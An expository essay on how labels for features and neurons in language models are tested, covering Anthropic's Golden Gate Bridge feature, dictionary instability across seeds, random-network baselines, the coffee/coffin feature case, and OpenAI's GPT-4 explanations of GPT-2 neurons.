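A label can match a feature's strongest activations and still describe the feature badly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, a typical piece of text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. It estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the activations, and compares the label to naming water "the drowning liquid". One reader replied that weighting each activation by its size would be fairer, because strong activations affect the model's output more. Templeton and colleagues also expect very weak activations to mean little.

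The right count depends on the use. If an engineer wants an alarm whenever the model is dealing with errors in code, a feature with many weak and irrelevant activations will raise many false alarms. A higher threshold removes some of these but also misses some real errors.

The converse question is how often the feature is active when a text *is* about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues say they found this hard to measure rigorously, and offer the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each occurrence.

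### Holding the entry high

To see how the feature affects the model's output, Templeton and colleagues fixed, or clamped, its activation at ten times the highest value they had observed. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answers that it has none because it is an AI. Anthropic reports that with the feature clamped, the answer began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The company let the public talk to this version for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it recommended spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

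The evidence for this result isn't circular. The label came from texts on which the feature was active, whereas Anthropic clamped the feature in conversations where it would otherwise have been inactive. If the label had been wrong, the model might have talked about tourism or fog, or produced gibberish. Anthropic concludes that the features shape the model's behaviour as well as correlating with concepts in the input, and that seems right for this feature.

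The intervention doesn't show that the label is complete, or that it is exact at ordinary activation levels. The feature could have a second role that appears only at low activations, or only together with certain other features, and clamping it at a very high value would hide this. No text in the sample had produced more than a tenth of the clamped value, so the model was working far outside its usual range. We need other evidence to know what the feature does at ordinary levels.

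Clamping also tests whether the feature is *sufficient* to make the model mention the bridge, not whether it is necessary. To test necessity, a researcher could set the feature to zero while the model answers ordinary questions about the bridge, such as what colour it is. If the answers stay just as good, they depend mostly on other features.

Templeton and colleagues tested another label more thoroughly. A feature was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program, which suggested labels such as "typo" or "Python error". They ruled out "Python error" because the feature was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, and "typo" because it was not active on "rihgt" in ordinary English. The feature was also active on division by zero and other mistakes with no misspelling, so they settled on "code error".

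When the researchers raised this feature on a correct program, the model predicted an error message the program would not have produced. When they pushed it far below zero on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the fault. They don't claim that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspect there are many others like it.

### Entries that split and absorb one another

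A larger learned dictionary can divide one feature into several more specific ones, which Templeton and colleagues call feature splitting. Their dictionary with 1 million entries had one feature for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. A larger dictionary of English, by contrast, usually keeps the words of the smaller one and adds rarer ones. There may be no answer to whether the model "really" has one San Francisco feature or eleven, since the number depends on how large a dictionary the researcher was able to train.

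The sparsity penalty encourages combined entries. Suppose that any text about San Francisco adds 3 units in one direction to the activations, and that a text about Alcatraz, the island prison in the city's bay, adds another 4 units at right angles to the first. The activation on Alcatraz texts is then the point (3, 4) from the earlier example. The penalty is 7 with separate entries for "San Francisco" and "Alcatraz", but 5 with one entry that combines them. A dictionary with room for the combined entry will tend to include it.

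But the "San Francisco" entry is inactive on texts about Alcatraz. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific entry has taken over part of the general one's role. In 2024 Chanin and colleagues found it in features for the first letters of words, which were active on most words beginning with a given letter but inactive on a few that had their own entries. Absorption makes labels harder to test. If the "San Francisco" feature is inactive on a page about Alcatraz, we might conclude that the label is wrong, or that the model doesn't connect the prison with the city. Both conclusions would be false in this example, because the gap would come entirely from the dictionary.

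Rare concepts may have no entry. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working entries. The model may still represent a borough that lacks its own entry through a combination of other entries, such as "outer London" and "beside the Thames". A missing entry for deception would therefore be poor evidence that a model doesn't represent deception.

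*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the lists of safety-related features that Anthropic published for its smallest and largest dictionaries. Only 7 of the 22 features from the smaller dictionary had a counterpart on the list for the larger one. A reader objected that the lists were never meant to be complete and bet, with 80% confidence, that a search of the whole dictionary would find more of the missing features. The tally alone is weak evidence about whether the entries are reproducible, which can be tested more cleanly.

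### A second dictionary of the same network

A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed. If the entries in its dictionary are the network's own units, a different seed should produce much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the seed. For one part of Meta's open language model Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their features.

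Paulo and Belrose found the same kind of disagreement across several layers of three language models, with two collections of text and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more consistent than a newer kind called TopK, which instead keeps a fixed number of the largest amounts. This was true even when both kinds used equally few entries. They conclude that a learned dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses.

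A label on one of the other 70% could still be accurate. If the entry is active on texts about lighthouses and only on those, "lighthouse" describes it correctly, even if the next dictionary has no such entry. But the network does not necessarily have a lighthouse unit just because one dictionary has a lighthouse entry.

The disagreement may also matter less than it seems from the 30% figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable features contributed most of what was needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most of them responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

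Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example in which they knew the right answer, and found that the unstable entries can reflect something real. Suppose a network represents something with a plane rather than a single direction. One autoencoder might describe the plane with three entries at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might use 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane, so both dictionaries describe the same plane but divide it differently. Each entry is 60° away from its nearest counterpart, so comparing the dictionaries entry by entry would find no match.

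Translators face a similar problem in deciding where one word ends and the next begins, but here a researcher can see the disagreement by running the program twice.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the null model that a label has to outperform. They built learned dictionaries for open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and for versions of each model with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they kept the model's original list of numbers for each token and randomised the rest. The third was the model before any training.

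For each dictionary, they sampled 100 features. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the feature. This kind of automated scoring has its own difficulties. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

Heap and colleagues also included a control in which every token received fresh random numbers each time it appeared, and its scores were close to chance. This shows that the test can fail, even though a network that has learned nothing passes it. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the small models, which may be why Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that similar scores distinguished trained from random networks in their one-layer model.

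The control suggests why a label can pass even when the network is untrained. In such a network, "coffee" still starts as the same list of numbers at every occurrence, and the same random weights act on it each time. Later activations therefore carry a recognisable trace of the word, which an autoencoder can find. The label "the word 'coffee'" passes because it is true of that entry, but it describes the text rather than what training has done.

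Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is shared equally among eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models it stayed low, and the features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

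An untrained network could easily have a direction for the English word "bridge", but nothing in it would map the Greek name of the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of the bridge to the same direction. The feature's responses to multilingual sentences and pictures are therefore much better evidence that its label describes something learned than a high score on ordinary English text. The average score for a whole dictionary combines features that require learning with features that an untrained network could also have.

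### Coffee and coffins

The coffee direction in the opening section was invented, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports over 150 real features whose labels mention coffee. The features came from a public set of learned dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of the model's 32 layers. Each dictionary has about 32,000 entries, which an automated system had already labelled.

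Some of these labels matched the features' behaviour well. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on an English paragraph about a café and on its German and Japanese translations. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but completed it with coffee when Ronge and colleagues increased the feature's activation.

A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, which it normally continued with "coffin". When they strongly reduced the feature, the model avoided that word and used alternatives such as "casket". Reducing a feature for the drink should make no difference to a sentence about a funeral, and reducing one for coffins in general should have affected "casket"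 too. Both the activations and the intervention therefore support the label "coff" over "coffee". A similar feature labelled "Morocco" was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

The mistake is easy to make because, in most collections of text, nearly every "coff" comes from a mention of coffee. A sample of passages that strongly activate the feature would therefore include many about coffee and perhaps none about coffins. This is the same problem as with the fish and the fishermen's fingers.

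Labels can also suggest differences between features that don't appear in their activations. Layer 18 had five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each feature, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words that should fit its label better than the other labels. If the labels were informative, each feature should have been the most active on its own words, after adjusting for how strongly each feature tends to activate. Two of the five were. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on "coffee" by itself but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

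Interventions were also sometimes unreliable. A modest increase in a tennis feature changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and the model mentioned tennis only after a larger increase. One feature labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues picked these cases as warnings, so the cases can't be used to estimate what share of labels are wrong. They argue that in safety-critical uses, a few easily found failures are already a concern. I think that is fair for a label somebody intends to rely on, but less fair as a judgment of dictionaries in general. In the coffin case, the dictionary entry was orderly but its label was wrong, and two simple tests were enough to correct the label.

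### Circles and curves

Better labels would not help if the network's own units aren't single directions. The network that added modulo 113 had no direction for the number 14. It placed all the numbers around circles, and it could add them because of their relative positions.

A sparse autoencoder can describe such a circle only by dividing it into pieces. If it has eight evenly spaced entries, no point is more than 22.5° from the nearest one, and using that entry alone misses at most 15% of the point's squared length. With 24 entries, the maximum falls below 2%. A researcher might label these 24 entries "numbers near 14", "numbers near 19" and so on. Each label could be accurate, but the list would leave out the circle that explains the addition. A larger dictionary would split the entries into narrower ranges, even though the network had not changed.

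Language models contain shapes like this too. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and showed by intervention that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In 2025 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position along a curve, and that each dictionary entry in a family covers one stretch of the curve. The planes that Gerasimov and colleagues recovered in 2026 also suggest that models contain such shapes, because the planes were reproducible even though the dictionary entries they were recovered from changed with every seed.

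Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can accept much of this. Templeton and colleagues themselves thought it quite plausible that some features have more than one dimension. Anthropic has since published a definition of linear representation that allows such features, provided they can be added to others and scaled up or down in intensity. On a circle of weekdays, the angle would give the day and the distance from the centre would show how strongly the text suggests that day.

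The second condition limits the possible shapes. If Tuesday and Thursday lay at the same angle but different distances, a strong Tuesday would look the same as a weak Thursday. Separate dictionary entries are therefore only one of the structures a linear account permits.

### Compared with neurons

Defenders also reply that an imperfect dictionary can still be better than labelling individual neurons. When Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random dictionary features with 100 random neurons, automated descriptions predicted the features' activations significantly better. They also read through 50 of each and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things. Finally, they checked whether the features merely duplicated neurons. For 82% of the features they examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

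*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* draws the opposite conclusion from the last figure. In its simulation of unrelated features and neurons, the best match stayed below 0.02, so a best match near 0.3 would mean that the features are tied to neurons far more closely than chance would allow. Both conclusions can be right, since a feature might be noticeably tied to certain neurons without copying any of them.

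The descriptions support the claim that dictionary features are easier for people to read than neurons, at least in this model. They support less strongly the claim that the features are closer to the units the model computes with, because Heap and colleagues obtained readable features from networks that had learned nothing. To test the second claim, we need to see what happens when a researcher removes features during a calculation.

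Templeton and colleagues tested which features a model used to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The model had to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California, and then to Sacramento. The researchers set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much less likely "Sacramento" became compared with "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were labelled "Kobe Bryant", "California", "capital", "Los Angeles" and "Los Angeles Lakers". When the sentence was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

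These labels could have proved wrong, but when the question changed, the features' effects changed to match. The result also goes beyond a bilingual dictionary, since it shows which features the model needs for which step, though not yet how one feature affects another. It would have been hard to find by looking at the most active features, because the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the sentence and the California feature the 97th.

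Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the same method found mainly features tied to the words of the question or the answer. A fair comparison would also run the same deletions on neurons. Tigges and colleagues later reported results for neurons in a different model, which suggest that neurons might do better in this comparison than Templeton and colleagues' 2024 readings of them imply.

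## GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2

An automated system wrote the label "references to coffee" for the feature that responded to "coff". The dictionaries it labelled have about a million entries between them, far too many for people to read through. Many such systems derive from one that OpenAI published in May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. They also used GPT-4 to grade the labels.

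### Three steps for each neuron

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which they tried to improve.

1. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and picked the five that contained a neuron's highest activations. GPT-4 read these excerpts, with the neuron's activation beside every token, and wrote a short label.
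2. GPT-4 then received the label and some new excerpts, this time without the activations, and predicted the activation on every token.
3. A program calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which became the label's score.

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI first set negative activations to zero and converted the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

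If a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

where each sum covers all the tokens. Suppose a neuron labelled "coffee" has activations of 0, 6, 2, 0, 9 and 0 on "the", "barista", "poured", "a", "latte" and the full stop. If GPT-4 predicts 0, 8, 0, 0, 10 and 0, the score is 0.97. Predictions that have nothing to do with the activations score about 0. The square of the score is the share of the variation that the predictions can account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

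### Most of the labels scored badly

OpenAI said in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700, or only 0.6%. Cammarata's 2026 audit revisited a figure of 1.7%, which uses a looser standard. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variation.

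Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 neurons with the best labels scored between 0.83 and 0.98, and that most of them were in the first few layers, near the input. OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores also fell sharply when the team labelled larger models, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024).

A low score could mean that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern, that the neuron is polysemantic, or that it responds to one thing for which people have no word. OpenAI acknowledges all three possibilities, and says that GPT-4's labels were worse than human-written ones. Researchers can check the method by labelling artificial features with known meanings. Atkinson and Feucht describe a related system by Singh and colleagues that found the right description for 88% of such features, and for about 67% when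 the example texts were restricted or a lot of noise was added. The example texts came from the same collection as the descriptions, which probably made the task easier. Even so, the result suggests that automated labelling can find a simple description when there is one.

### Where the procedure could be circular

Lee and colleagues say that GPT-4 made its predictions on excerpts it had not seen when it wrote the label. This avoids the most obvious form of circular evidence. But Huang and colleagues point out that the score came from only ten excerpts, and that five of them again contained the neuron's strongest activations. If a neuron responds most strongly to coffee and more weakly to tea, toast and alarm clocks, new excerpts containing its strongest activations will support the label "coffee" as well as the old ones did.

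The other five excerpts were random. Random excerpts can expose such a label, but they are inefficient because most neurons are active so rarely that a handful of excerpts may contain no activity. Atkinson and Feucht give this as a reason for mixing random excerpts with ones that strongly activate the neuron.

GPT-4 also both wrote the labels and scored them. It might have worded them in ways that helped another copy of GPT-4 but told a person little. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people also preferred the higher-scoring labels. Chen addressed the problem more directly by giving GPT-4's labels for the 400 neurons to a different model, Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. Jev's predictions scored 0.197 on average, a little better than GPT-4's own. When Chen shuffled the labels among the neurons, Jev's score fell to 0.017. Jev's makers don't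 disclose its training data, so it might have seen OpenAI's published results, but the simplest explanation is that the labels contain some information that another model can use.

GPT-4's labels passed only if the activations it predicted from them matched those measured in GPT-2 XL, and usually they did not. GPT-4 therefore could not pass its own labels just by being consistent.

Changing the marker can still change the score a lot. Lee and colleagues picked neurons whose original labels had scored above 0.35, had GPT-4 write new labels with the original instructions, and used GPT-3.5 as the marker. The new labels scored 0.23 on average. The weaker marker may explain part of the fall, and selection may explain part too, since a group chosen for high scores on a noisy test tends to score lower the second time.

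Five of the researchers also looked at the activations of neurons from this group and rated how well the new labels explained the neurons' behaviour. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5. A label can evidently look very good to someone comparing it with a neuron's activations and still predict those activations poorly.

Using new excerpts or a new marker doesn't remove the circularity in vocabulary, because every label is still something GPT-4 can put into a short English phrase. This limit is far looser than Network Dissection's fixed list. If a neuron responds to something with no English description, GPT-4 has to write the nearest phrase, and predictions based on it should score badly.

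Bills and colleagues also tried changing the feature to suit the label. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and predict its activations, and adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the predictions better. They repeated the labelling and adjustment several times. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This is close to circular by definition, since the search keeps only directions that GPT-4 can describe. The high score shows that such directions exist, but not that the network uses them, and an untrained network might contain some too.

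### A coffee label on 10,000 sentences

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 sentences that weren't used to choose its label. The label "coffee" is true of 60 of the 10,000, and the feature is active on 45 of those 60.

| | About coffee | Not about coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Feature inactive | 15 | 9,885 | 9,900 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

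Huang and colleagues define precision as the share of the label's predictions that are right, which is 45/60, or 75%. Recall is the share of the feature's activity that the label predicts, which is 45/100, or 45%. So the feature is active on most sentences about coffee, but most of its activity is on sentences about other things. Even so, its ten strongest examples could all be about coffee.

Accuracy alone can hide this. Predictions from the label are correct for 9,930 sentences, an accuracy of 99.3%, but always predicting "inactive" would give 99%. The F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, is more informative, and here it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.45/(0.75 + 0.45) = 0.56.

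As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the result also changes if we weight activations by their size. If the feature's average activation is 8 on the 45 coffee sentences and 2 on the other 55, coffee accounts for 360 of the 470 units of activation, or 77%.

Suppose we test the label on the five strongest sentences, all about coffee, and five random ones. The label and the feature disagree on only 70 of the 10,000 sentences. The chance that five random sentences include none of these is 0.993⁵, or about 97%, so the label will nearly always match the feature on all ten. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of argument to explain how a label that is wrong in half the cases where it predicts activity can get a perfect score from GPT-4.

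*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 17 ways of scoring labels on tasks with known answers, using GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Ordinary correlation came first, with scores of 0.992 and 0.999 for the two models, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on a mixture of top and random examples came 15th, with 0.671 and 0.770. Plain accuracy did almost as badly. The weakness of OpenAI's score therefore seems to come more from choosing so few examples from the two extremes than from using correlation.

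### A meaning that changes with the texts

Held-out sentences are little help if they all come from the same kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, found that a neuron could seem to represent one simple concept when it represented something far more complicated. People looked for properties shared by a neuron's example sentences, which were drawn from four collections of text. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

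Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this to how BERT arranges its activations and to the fact that any common collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. New sentences from a collection of café reviews might seem to confirm the label "coffee" for a direction that tracks breakfast, just as new photographs of fishermen would seem to support "fish" for a feature that responds to fingers. The researchers therefore distinguished a direction that tracks a concept within one data set from one that does so generally.

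OpenAI accepts that even high-scoring labels could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. To test this, a researcher should score each label on texts from a different source than those used to write it, not just on separate texts from the same source.

The choice of examples matters for pictures too. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, used GPT-4.1 to label features of image networks and then to predict from each label which held-out pictures would activate the feature. Guessing would give an F1 score of about 50%. On satellite images, labels written from the most extreme examples scored 65.0%, while labels written from examples across the upper half of the feature's activations scored 71.2%. On microscope slides of tissue, the scores were 63.6% with the most extreme examples and 69.9% with examples from the upper 60%.

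One reason is that the strongest examples can be atypical. Meissen and colleagues mention a feature for pale staining, which may be most active on slides with no tissue at all. The strongest examples also resemble one another, which makes it harder for GPT-4.1 to identify what all the active pictures share. Stronger examples generally helped on computer-generated faces, which contain fewer oddities.

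GPT-4.1 again both wrote and scored the labels, but Meissen and colleagues also tested the scoring on directions they had trained to detect known properties of the faces. The correct labels for these directions scored 88.2%, and GPT-4.1's labels scored 85.2%. The correct labels don't reach 100% because the directions don't detect the properties perfectly.

### The best GPT-2 labels, tested again

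Huang and colleagues looked for both kinds of mistake in 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. To find false predictions of activity, they had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that each label covered and put each one in a sentence. To find activity that the label missed, they searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron was active, then asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand.

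On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56, which happens to match the F1 score of the invented coffee label. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's labels were far better than random ones. But these were supposed to be the best 0.6% of GPT-4's labels. Within this group, the scores from GPT-4 had a slightly negative correlation with the F1 scores, at −0.1.

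The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labelled "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

The wording of some labels is also ambiguous. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover mozzarella, all Italian food or takeaways in general. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues left out ambiguous test sentences, but anyone who uses a label has to decide what it covers. If they decide after seeing the activations, the evidence for the label becomes circular again.

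Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language or another language with exact rules. This would remove the ambiguity but could also narrow the label vocabulary.

People could do the marking instead of GPT-3.5, though this is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note in *Beyond Top Activations* that studies usually show paid raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most. Their methods for choosing inputs and combining ratings let raters judge labels for image networks across the whole range of activations, at about a fortieth of the usual cost.

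### Cheaper tests, and how to pass them without the label

Marking is also the expensive part when a language model does it. When Lee and colleagues compared five sets of instructions using versions of GPT-3.5, writing the labels cost about $2.50 per thousand neurons and marking them cost $80. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two cheaper tests, in which the marker answers yes or no instead of giving a number for every token. In detection, the marker reads a passage and decides whether anything in it fits the label. In fuzzing, the marker sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens fit the label.

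Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for features, takes the active passages in its fuzzing tests from different levels of activation, which partly addresses the problem of strong examples. But untrained networks can also do well on tests like these, and Chen found that a simple rule can pass them without using the label.

For 500 features of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia's active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted was right 97.9% of the time, with active and inactive passages weighted equally. The language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it highlighted, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the highlights in the inactive passages were really at random positions, the rule would be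 right 88.0% of the time, which isn't clearly better than the models.

The models probably weren't following this rule. Each correctly accepted nine or ten of the eleven active passages in which the middle token was not highlighted, whereas the rule would have rejected all eleven. So the labels may still have helped, but a score of 84% isn't good evidence that they did, since a judge could score higher without reading them.

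Chen found a coding mistake in delphi, a widely used program for labelling and scoring features, that made the evidence for its labels partly circular. The program used the same random seed to choose the examples for writing a label and the examples for testing it, so for every feature in Chen's sample, ten of the fifty test passages had already been used to write the label.

OpenAI's original test has a similar weakness, because the score depends much more on telling active passages from inactive ones than on finding the right words within them. The published files list each neuron's five most active passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none in the rest gives an average score of 0.227, well above GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this method.

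To remove the clue about position, Chen cut passages from ordinary web text at random places. On 49 features, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019 respectively. Comparing against shuffled labels is easy and gives much better evidence that a label matters than a high score alone. The clue may not have distorted earlier comparisons between labels, since Jev ranked the features in much the same order on the old and new passages.

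### Labels from what a feature does

All these scores depend only on when a feature is active, not on its effect on the network. Researchers usually test labels this way. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey, lists ten studies that scored labels by predicting activations and only three that tested them by intervening on the feature.

Bills and colleagues did devise a test that takes the effect into account. They replaced a neuron's real activations with GPT-4's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed. The score was

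1 − (change with predicted activations)/(change with the neuron's average activation)

If replacing a neuron's activations with GPT-4's predictions changes GPT-2's output by 0.02 units, and replacing them with a constant average changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. Because this test is slow, "Language models can explain neurons in language models" mostly uses correlation, which it reports is a reasonable substitute. But even a perfect score would mean only that GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations well enough to preserve its effect, so a neuron labelled "years" could score perfectly even if its effect had nothing to do with years.

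Huang and colleagues tested that connection with interchange interventions, like the earlier swaps between two sums. As an illustration, they imagine giving a model the text "The year after 2023 is" but replacing the activation of a neuron labelled "years" with the one from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron supplies the year, the model should now answer 2001. Their tasks for GPT-2 XL included converting units, comparing numbers, choosing the tense of a verb and naming capital cities. Swapping activations in neurons selected using GPT-4's labels usually worked no better than swapping them in random neurons, though labels about numbers gave somewhat better results.

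Swapping all the neurons in those layers did change the answers, so the layers contained the information. Choosing the neurons that were measured to be most active on the relevant words also worked much better than choosing them by GPT-4's labels. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still more than a thousand neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as the label predicted.

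In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed writing labels from a feature's effects, which makes sense if the labels are supposed to describe those effects. In one method, they increase a feature's activation, see which tokens become more likely, and have a language model write a label from those tokens. In another, they instead calculate which tokens the feature's direction would favour if it acted directly on the model's output. They found that these labels described features' effects better than labels written from inputs, and that combining the two gave the best results overall. The calculation is less suitable for features in early layers, which act mostly through later layers.

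A label based on a neuron's inputs and a label based on its outputs can differ without either being wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could be causing later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be helping to count sentences. The input label "full stops" is correct in both cases, so it can't show which is happening. Adding the output label "makes capital letters more likely" gives a rule with a condition and a result, which is closer to part of a correspondence than a dictionary entry is. The difference between the two labels shows what the neuron contributes, whereas a neuron labelled "full stops" for both inputs and outputs might only be passing information along.

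Sometimes the disagreement reveals a mistake. Suppose a feature's inputs suggest "coffee" and its effects suggest "morning". The network may be using coffee as a clue to the time of day, in which case both labels are right. Or the feature may respond to breakfast in general, in which case "coffee" is too narrow. Testing the feature on a text about porridge at dawn and another about espresso at midnight would help us decide. We should keep both labels if it is active only on the espresso text, and drop "coffee" if it is active only on the porridge text.

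When both labels survive, which one to use depends on the task. Detecting when a model is processing text about coffee requires the label from inputs, along with its precision and recall on the kind of text the model will see. Someone who wants to stop the model from mentioning coffee needs the label from outputs, tested at the intervention strength they plan to use. If they instead look up "coffee" in a list of input labels and switch off that feature, they could find that the model still mentions coffee but no longer says "good morning".

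## Natural language autoencoders: sentences as labels

GPT-4 labelled neurons by reading texts on which they were active, much as a person would. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic describe a model that takes in an activation itself and puts it into ordinary sentences. Their method, the natural language autoencoder, compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the compressed version is a passage of English.

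### From an activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model.

1. The target model, which doesn't change, reads a text. The researchers record the activation (the whole list of numbers) that one layer produces at one token. For the Claude models they studied, this layer was about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The recorded activation takes the place of the list of numbers for one of the prompt's tokens. The verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets.
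3. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer in question, reads only those snippets and produces a new list of numbers.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring the new list closer to the original. It also rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the match by

1 − (average squared error)/(average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

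If always guessing the mean gives an error of 50 and the rebuilt activations give 15, the score is 1 − 15/50 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garble while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore gave both copies a warm start by first training them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. To get the summaries, they asked Claude what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text, and they admit that this "leads the witness". The label vocabulary is nearly all of English, but Claude's guesses influenced what the verbaliser learned to mention.

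The label "coffee" for direction 1,204 applies to every text on which that direction might be active, so researchers can test it on new texts. A description of an activation covers only one token in one text. It can be much more specific than a label, such as "a complaint about a cold flat white, probably leading to a request for a refund", but researchers can't use it to predict activations on other texts. They can still judge how reliable the verbaliser is by testing it on many activations.

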